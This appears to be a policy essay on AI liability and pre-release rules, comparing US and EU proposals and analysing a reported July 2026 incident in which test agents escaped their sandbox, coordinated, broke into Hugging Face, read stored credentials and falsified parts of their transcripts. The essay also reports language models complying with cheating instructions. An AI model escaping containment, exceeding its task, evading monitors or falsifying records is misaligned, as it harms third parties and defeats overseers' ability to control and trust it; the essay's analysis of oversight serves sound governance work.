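Compulsory insurance would change A's decision. An insurer that covers the full €1 million expects to pay €100,000 without the fix and €40,000 with it. If the premium reflects that difference, A saves €60,000 in premiums by spending €20,000 on the fix, and the insurer pays victims in full. But the insurer has to be able to tell whether A made the fix, because if it charges every developer the same premium, A saves nothing by making it.

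The argument for insurance is strongest when A is strictly liable, meaning that it pays even if it took care. Under a negligence rule, A would owe nothing once it had made the fix. Even the start-up would then make the fix, because spending €20,000 would spare it an expected bill of €30,000. This assumes that victims can always prove that A skipped the fix. If they succeed only half the time, the start-up's expected bill falls to €15,000 and it would skip the fix. If they succeed only one time in ten, so would a rich developer.

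### Many contributors, none of them the cause

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many officials shape a decision that nobody seems responsible for the result. AI agents raise a similar problem, and because of it a victim can lose her case even when she has all the evidence.

In a negligence case, a claimant must usually show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused her harm. In the example, A's fix would have prevented six in ten of the harms, so she can win against A. B's monitoring would have prevented five in ten, which is not more than half, so on a strict view she loses against B.

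The problem gets worse with more firms. Suppose A, B, the maker of a browser plug-in and the operator of the freight agent each skipped a precaution that alone would have prevented 30% of such harms. If the precautions work independently, together they would have prevented 76%. The victim could prove that all four were careless and still lose against each one.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the test for proving who caused a harm. In 2002 Britain's highest court allowed workers with cancer caused by asbestos to claim compensation from any employer that had wrongly exposed them to it, although none could show which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. It is unclear whether judges would do the same in cases involving AI agents.

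Srinivasan (2026) observes that the current debate assumes a simple chain from developer to deployer to user. She wants policymakers to require infrastructure for tracing harm before courts have to improvise. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve the problem of fragmented responsibility. Both seem right. Traceable records would show what each of the four firms did. But the victim would still face the 30% problem unless the law let her claim the whole loss from any careless contributor and left the firms to settle their shares among themselves.

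### Strict liability for developers

Several American proposals put most of the loss on the developer. According to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the draft as intended to make it easier for third parties to sue.

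The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes in the same direction. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That would plausibly cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer. It would probably not cover B's own loss when the agent orders forty chairs instead of twenty, because B is the customer rather than a third party. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

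Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has floated a narrower liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc (2026), citing Politico, reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that he did so after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The proposal is notable because it would cover Altman's own company, but it leaves out most of what a purchasing agent might do wrong. A very large company can also bear such liability more easily than a smaller rival.

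One argument for strict liability is that even reasonable care may not eliminate the risk to outsiders. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework in that case. In the example, a 4% chance of harm remains even if A is careful. Under negligence, outsiders bear the resulting €40,000 of expected harm while A and B keep the profits. Under strict liability, A bears it and can add it to the price of the model.

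The law professor Gabriel Weil also argues that current law may have a gap. Stanciuc reports that Weil told Bloomberg agents could do things that would be crimes for a human and that "no one could be liable under current law". The main US anti-hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when nobody told the agent to hack anything. In 2024 Weil proposed extra damages for near misses. A company cannot compensate anyone after a true catastrophe, so courts would make it pay for the risk of one when a smaller accident shows that it had taken that risk.

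US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wants "the creators" to be liable, but he argues that existing law can achieve this better than new rules. The evidence is against him for now. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that some legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability law is strong enough, and that there are few precedents on who pays for damage an agent causes.

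Critics of strict liability can point out that a developer does not know what deployers connect to its model. If the developer pays for all the harm, it will raise its price for careful and careless deployers alike, and the careful ones will subsidise the rest. This is a good reason to let the developer recover money from a deployer that ignored an obvious precaution, but a weaker reason to make the victim find out which of them was careless.

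The worry about useful products is harder to answer. Suppose the agent is worth €50,000 to B and another €30,000 to B's customers, who get lower prices. The agent is worth having, because this total benefit of €80,000 exceeds its €60,000 cost with the fix. But if A passes the whole €60,000 on to B, B will not buy it. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI mostly fits traditional liability law. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of the scholarship, *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he sees distinctive problems only for complex systems and for those that benefit third parties, as this agent does. A negligence rule would keep the agent on the market, but only because the people it harms would bear €40,000 of its costs. A taxpayer subsidy would be fairer to those people, though a government would have to find out which agents deserve one.

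### The AI LEAD Act's division

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, divides liability in more detail than the other proposals. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and breaking an express promise about the product. It would be strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if it had "exercised all possible care". This is narrower than liability for all harm, because the victim would have to prove a defect.

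B would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But if A is insolvent or out of the court's reach, B is liable in A's place and can then try to recover the money from A. This rule serves some of the same purposes as compulsory insurance. B has a reason to ask about A's finances and to insist on the fix, because B may have to pay if the start-up with €300,000 cannot. The rule helps less when B is also small.

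Under the bill, B cannot be sued for careless monitoring. In the version of the example where monitoring is cheap, the bill would therefore get A to make the fix but give B little reason to monitor while A is solvent. State law could still give B a reason, because the bill overrides only state law that conflicts with it.

The bill would also stop A from unreasonably limiting its liability in its contract with B. It counts financial injury as harm, which the EU's Product Liability Directive does not. Yet B probably could not sue over its mistaken €4,000 order, because the clause on who may sue lists attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies. The headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", so the omission may be an oversight.

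Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* welcomes the bill for holding AI companies accountable, and refers to parents who testified to the Senate about children they lost after abuse by chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents the trial lawyers who would bring the cases, also endorsed it.

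### Fault with easier proof

The European Commission proposed a milder approach in 2022, the AI Liability Directive. Claimants would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, but a court could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system and presumed a breach of duty if the defendant refused.

The draft also let a court presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the system's output if the claimant proved the fault, proved that the output had caused her damage, and the link was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if proving the link was excessively difficult. The defendant could always rebut the presumption. In the example with four firms, a claimant might have met the "reasonably likely" standard against a firm whose precaution would have prevented 30% of the harms.

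The proposal created no new grounds for a claim, so it would not have helped the local furniture maker whom the agent left off its shortlist. It might have helped the rejected job applicant a lot, because it covered any damage for which national law on fault allows a claim, while the Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination as such.

The European Commission withdrew the draft in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. The European Parliament argued about it again on 22 October 2026, as Stanciuc reports. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

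Kokalari's argument is a good objection to new safety duties, some of which would duplicate duties that do not apply yet. It is a weaker one to liability, because the fines that authorities can impose under the AI Act do not go to victims. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the AI Act sufficient. But in the same podcast, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute lists Axel Voss, a member of Kokalari's own group, among those who see gaps in the law.

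A US Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for hacking by AI agents if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability. According to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, the bill also covers the agents' operators and includes both civil and criminal liability. The threat of prosecution matters for a start-up with €300,000, because bankruptcy wouldn't protect its managers from prison.

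### Safe harbours and compulsory insurance

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813, the certification bill, would have given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury and property damage. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield developers from many claims when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses their product, if the developers publish how the model works and where it fails.

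Supporters say that companies need to know in advance what they must do to avoid liability, and that the promise of immunity will persuade them to join a voluntary scheme. In the example, this works if the certifier requires A to make the fix. If the certifier overlooks it, A is certified and immune without making the fix, and outsiders bear the full €100,000. The AI LEAD Act is more cautious, since a court may take compliance with safety regulations into account but may still find the product defective. That gives A less certainty, but someone harmed because a certifier missed a problem can still bring a claim.

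Insurance relies on the judgment of a company that loses money when it misjudges a risk. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that the leading AI companies would own together. It would enforce standards, let members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. The members understand one another's technology better than an ordinary insurer does, and they would help pay for one another's mistakes. But they might be slow to demand a costly precaution that they would then have to take themselves.

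US nuclear power law is a precedent. It requires plant operators to carry insurance, and if an accident at any one plant costs more than its insurance covers, all operators share the excess, up to a cap. The cap keeps the industry insurable, but it also means that operators do not bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

Insurers may be unwilling to cover AI. Since January 2026 American insurers have had standard clauses for excluding generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. They have few past losses on which to base a premium, and one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Making insurance compulsory before anyone was willing to sell it would in effect ban small developers. A government could begin by requiring a modest minimum of cover for dangerous uses, or it could insure the largest losses itself.

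These approaches can be combined. The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from ARI, an American advocacy group, calls for more work on combining several approaches to liability for agents. For serious harm to outsiders, a good combination would be strict liability for the developer, a right to recover from careless deployers, and insurance for companies that could not pay. B and A can settle liability for a wasted €4,000 in their contract.

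| Proposal | Who would pay | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive (EU) | Whoever was at fault, with easier proof | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Mainly the developer | Bill |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill (US) | Developers and operators, for hacking | Bill |
| CLAIM Act (US) | The developer, even if careful | Draft |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | The developer, for unintended acts against third parties | Discussion draft |
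| Altman's framework | Companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks alone | Suggestion |

The American bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

### The moral crumple zone

Most of these proposals say little about C. That may be deliberate, since an office worker can hardly pay €1 million. But C can still lose a job or face prosecution, and other people have an interest in blaming C.

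The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system and the companies behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's cases include Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving pilots who rarely flew by hand at that height to deal with a confusing situation. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors.

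A later case fits Elish's idea even better. In 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one and had disabled the car's own emergency braking when Uber's software was driving. Elish's idea applies even when the human is partly to blame, if her share of the blame is much larger than her share of the control.

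C's position at B is similar. If B sends C 200 orders a day and C misses a bad one, B can truthfully say that C approved it. Holding C liable would do little to prevent the next error, because C cannot hire a second reviewer or change the model. Some legal systems already limit employees' liability. German courts, for instance, do not make employees repay their employer for losses they cause through slight carelessness.

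The RISE Act would leave a doctor liable for a model's wrong diagnosis, even though trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when ChatGPT gave them bad advice. The bill's defenders can reply that the developer must first disclose the model's weaknesses, and that a doctor is paid to exercise judgment. That defence is reasonable for weaknesses a doctor could detect in the time available, but for other errors the bill shifts liability to someone who cannot prevent them.

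In June 2026, by contrast, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). Google both develops and deploys the summaries, so the court did not have to divide the loss between two companies.

### When the user is vague on purpose

Some users do deserve the blame. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants to test whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In the basic task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

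| How participants reported | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| Through explicit rules, such as which number to report for a three | About 75% |
| By setting a goal between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit" | 12% to 16% |

Another group chose the machine's training data, and they also cheated more than people who had to write rules. The pattern held whether participants had to use the machine or could choose to. Apparently, many people who would not type "report a six" were willing to ask the machine for profit and leave the method to it.

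In other experiments, participants wrote plain-language instructions to a person or a language model. When the instructions asked for outright cheating on the die rolls, human agents complied 42% of the time and the models 93%. In a task that imitated tax evasion, the figures were 26% and 61%. Warnings built into the system reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. An explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating worked better than a general appeal to ethics.

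The stakes were small, and no visible victim lost money on the die rolls. The models are at least about two years old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The effect of the goal setting is less likely to have changed, because it concerns people's behaviour rather than the models'.

These results count against any rule that holds users liable only for what they expressly told an agent to do. Suppose C writes "get D below €150 a chair, I don't care how", and the agent invents a rival offer. If C could avoid liability by showing that C never asked for a lie, users would have a reason to give the kind of instruction under which people cheated most. A better test is whether C could see that a dishonest act was a likely way to reach the goal and went ahead anyway.

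The same test protects users whose instructions are vague for innocent reasons. Participants who turned the dial to "maximise profit" knew they could earn more only by misreporting. C's request for "forty chairs by the end of the month" does not require dishonesty, so C should not be liable for a lie the agent tells while carrying it out.

The experiments also count against putting all the blame on the user. The share of honest people fell from about 95% to 16% or less when the interface changed, and A or B designs the interface. If B's order form offers a slider marked "maximum savings", B has made it easy not to ask how the agent saves money. More than half the human agents refused to cheat outright on the die rolls, and a purchasing clerk might refuse to lie to D. B loses that safeguard, which it may never have noticed, when it uses an AI agent instead. A can train its model to refuse,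 and B can tell the agent in every instruction not to invent competing offers.

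## What rules apply before an AI system is released?

Most of the duties covered so far begin when somebody sells an AI system or puts it to use. Firm B has to oversee its hiring agent only once the agent is in use, and developer A is liable for a defective model only once the model is on the market. The EU AI Act takes this timing from product safety law. An unreleased product can usually hurt only the people who work where it is made, and many prototypes are never released. A sale also sets a clear date for duties to begin and identifies a company to hold responsible.

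Legislators regulate some research before any product is released because the research itself can harm outsiders. A drug company needs approval before it tries a new medicine on volunteers, and a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses must contain them even if it never sells anything. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, which is an argument for regulating some AI research in the same way.

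### What the EU's research exemption covers

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. B can therefore try out its hiring agent on last year's applications without any duties under the Act. The exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, so B can't rely on it to try the agent on this year's applicants. Article 2 also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, such as a model that a university runs only in experiments.

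Other laws still apply under either exemption. If B's agent gains access to a real supplier account during a test and orders forty chairs from seller D, B probably has to honour the order.

AI companies also use unreleased models in their own work. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Pistillo argues that the testing exemption ends when a company's own staff start to use a system, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. On this reading, the Act covers internal use except when the sole purpose is scientific research.

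The argument is plausible for a system that a company uses in Europe, but the definition refers to own use "in the Union", so it may not cover a company that uses its system only in California. For general-purpose models, as opposed to systems built on them, the Act mentions only placing them on the market. Pistillo accepts that the question is still open.

A narrower exemption would also burden universities. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish code and models alongside their papers may already fall under the Act. To cover large companies' tests but spare universities, lawmakers could limit the duty to models above a certain size.

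### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with more safeguards than it had in the test.

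The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may have been impossible. Many agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, some despite recognising that it went beyond their assigned tasks.

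| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in the test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and takes the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 9 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts off their access |
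| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs the public |

Hugging Face therefore detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. The source became known a week after Hugging Face cut the agents off. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, still unaware of its part in the attack, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

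Meta and Anthropic later said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Who permitted, checked and could stop the test?

OpenAI itself approved the test, and no American law required it to get anyone else's permission. Hugging Face had no say in the decision, although the test ended up reaching its servers.

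OpenAI also did the checking. In late May, weeks before the alert of 27 June, one of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet. The report acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages to one another in early July. It also says that OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but monitoring systems tend to do well on incidents their designers have already studied.

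The independent check came afterwards. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment but accepted free use of its models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, excluded its own investigation and remedies from their review, and could remove non-public information from their report. They found that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says so.

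The reviewers admit that they let "often-unreliable" AI agents do much of the reading because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also admit that worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions in drafting the report. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified, so even a complete set of records needed checking. METR has since asked for deeper access in future investigations, including the ability to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder.

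OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, but judged it unnecessary. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but could not end the test. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping it five and a half hours after the first alert. In that time, the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause a test and who may approve a restart. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if staff do not respond to an alert, much as a self-driving car must stop safely if its user does not take over. Both changes are sensible, but they are company policy, which OpenAI can change.

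### Who is liable for the intrusion?

No court has decided this yet. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million of computing, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Neither request was a lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law and that OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general have told OpenAI to preserve evidence, according to Park's *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI* (2026).

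In a negligence case, the decision of 27 June would probably be the claimant's best evidence. OpenAI could reply that the agents used previously unknown flaws in its systems. If California law applied, AB 316 would bar the company from using the agents' autonomy as a defence.

### The European Commission's inquiries

In October the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office had judged that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the office's first requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One of the security questions was whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot escape.

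By early December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open one in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The legal dispute is whether the Act covers tests that go wrong. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not police the testing phase, but the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

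Scannell's argument seems stronger here. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to somebody, and OpenAI did not supply its research model to Hugging Face. The exception for real-world tests does not fit well either, because it concerns tests that a company intends to run outside the laboratory. Bot Mutiny adds that the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a lab. That comparison is a good argument for changing the Act, but a weaker one for reading it as already covering escapes.

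Stanciuc, again citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This may be a better route. Companies with the most powerful models on the EU market must assess and reduce those models' risks, and the EU's code of practice, described below, applies this duty to a model's whole life, including development. This approach would fit GPT-5.6 Sol better than the research model, because OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model.

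The duty has applied since August 2025, but Soares (2026) notes that the Commission could not investigate or impose fines until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the intrusion ended. OpenAI could argue that it cannot be fined for what happened before that date, although this argument would not cover a failure that continued into August.

### What frontier developers must do now

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models. Four sets of rules already cover their work before release, but none requires them to wait for government approval.

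| Rule | Main duty before release | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and reduce serious risks, test the model, keep it secure | In force since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Withhold a model whose risks are unacceptable | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | In force from 1 January 2027 |

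**California's SB 53** places its strictest duties on developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which roughly means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, whereas it is unclear whether the EU's Act covers that stage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

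The law is less useful for an incident like the one in July. A developer must normally report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the intrusion caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents' falsified transcripts might qualify, though OpenAI could dispute that they showed a higher risk.

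**New York's RAISE Act** will require incident reports within 72 hours and create an office to oversee developers. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

**The EU's code of practice** has the clearest rule on withholding a model. A company that signs it must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and may continue to develop, release or use a model only if the risk stays below that level. Otherwise, it must take measures such as withholding or withdrawing the model. The weakness is that the company sets the level itself, although the Commission can examine its reasoning. Signatories must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already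 shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

The code also requires a company to make specific people or bodies responsible for overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring it and checking that the others do their jobs. The company must give them enough money, staff and information. These rules address one of OpenAI's failures, in which some staff knew about the agents' messages but the leaders in charge did not understand how important they were. But OpenAI had signed the code a year earlier, which suggests that assigning responsibility on paper is not enough.

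At the federal level, Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 promotes AI innovation and security. Perez quotes its statement that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. The government can still ask a company to delay a release, as it did with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI delayed under protest on the basis of a voluntary agreement.

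### Proposals for approval and outside evaluators

Members of Congress have made three main proposals, none of which is law. Hashim and colleagues, who compared them in December, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. In October Politico published a fourth proposal, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

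| Proposal | Approval or other limits | Evaluators | Power to block | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Evaluations under the new regulator | Dangerous models | Stronger state laws remain |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Evaluations under the new regulator | Dangerous models | Stronger state laws remain |
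| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies | Dangerous models | Stronger state laws remain |
| Anthropic's bill | No general approval | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | Only if the government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws |

The MONITOR Act's approval rule is the strictest on release, but it would not by itself have prevented the July intrusion, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model. Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, would have had a better chance of preventing it, because they could have seen the 27 June alert and asked why the test was still running. They would have needed the authority to ask, and someone would have had to be obliged to answer them.

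Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out a plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. He also wants the government to be able to block risky training, which would cover models that a company never releases. He opposes a general pause but proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

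Anthropic's leaked bill is more cautious than its chief executive's essay. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Its clause on state law matters because the main American statutes on this subject, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, are state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

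### Would approval do more harm than good?

Delaying the release of an AI system has drawbacks, including for people who are trying to prevent harm. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It had to use a model it could download and run itself. A long wait for approval would similarly keep better tools from defenders.

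Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose a 60-day review delays a model that would be worth $10 million a day to its users. The review then costs them $600 million, and is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points. Nobody can measure that reduction well, especially when a model may behave differently in a test. A fixed deadline would at least limit the cost, though legislators would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would favour the company, while automatic refusal would let the regulator block a release by doing nothing.

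Large companies may also shape the rules to keep out competitors. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". A company worth over a trillion dollars can pay for evaluators more easily than a start-up can. The usual remedy is to exempt smaller firms, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. This reduces their compliance costs but doesn't limit large companies' influence over what the rules require. Anthropic's bill shows why that influence needs watching. It would leave evaluators unlicensed and make it hard for the government to block a model, and both provisions would make the rules easier on Anthropic, whatever their effect on its rivals.

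The fear of government misuse also has some basis. The government published no evidence for the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and an official with a permanent power to block models could use it to punish a company for its politics. Anthropic would make the government prove its case in court first. That would prevent many abuses, but "imminent catastrophic risk" is a very high standard. The government could hardly have met it in early July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew that anything was wrong. The limits that Perez proposes for stop orders, including stated reasons and an early expiry date, might allow a lower standard of proof for blocking models without inviting abuse.

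The shortage of expertise that hampers inspections would affect approvals too. The EU unit that enforces the rules on general-purpose models had 36 staff when its powers began, according to The Next Web. In the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, the lawyer Fiona Phillips describes "an imbalance of power" between developers and the institutions meant to hold them to account. Supporters of approval reply that a regulator can hire independent evaluators, and that it will never build expertise without work to do. Three outsiders learned a lot at OpenAI in six days, but they depended on the company for access and on AI agents for much of the reading.

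Expertise did not prevent the intrusion at OpenAI either. The company had some of the world's best-qualified staff, and they let the test continue. By 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken control of an internal service, but it resumed testing two days later, and the agents reached the internet the day after that. A simple rule might have worked better. It would require the company to stop any test in which an agent gains access that nobody gave it, and to restart only after someone outside the team has confirmed that the problem is fixed.
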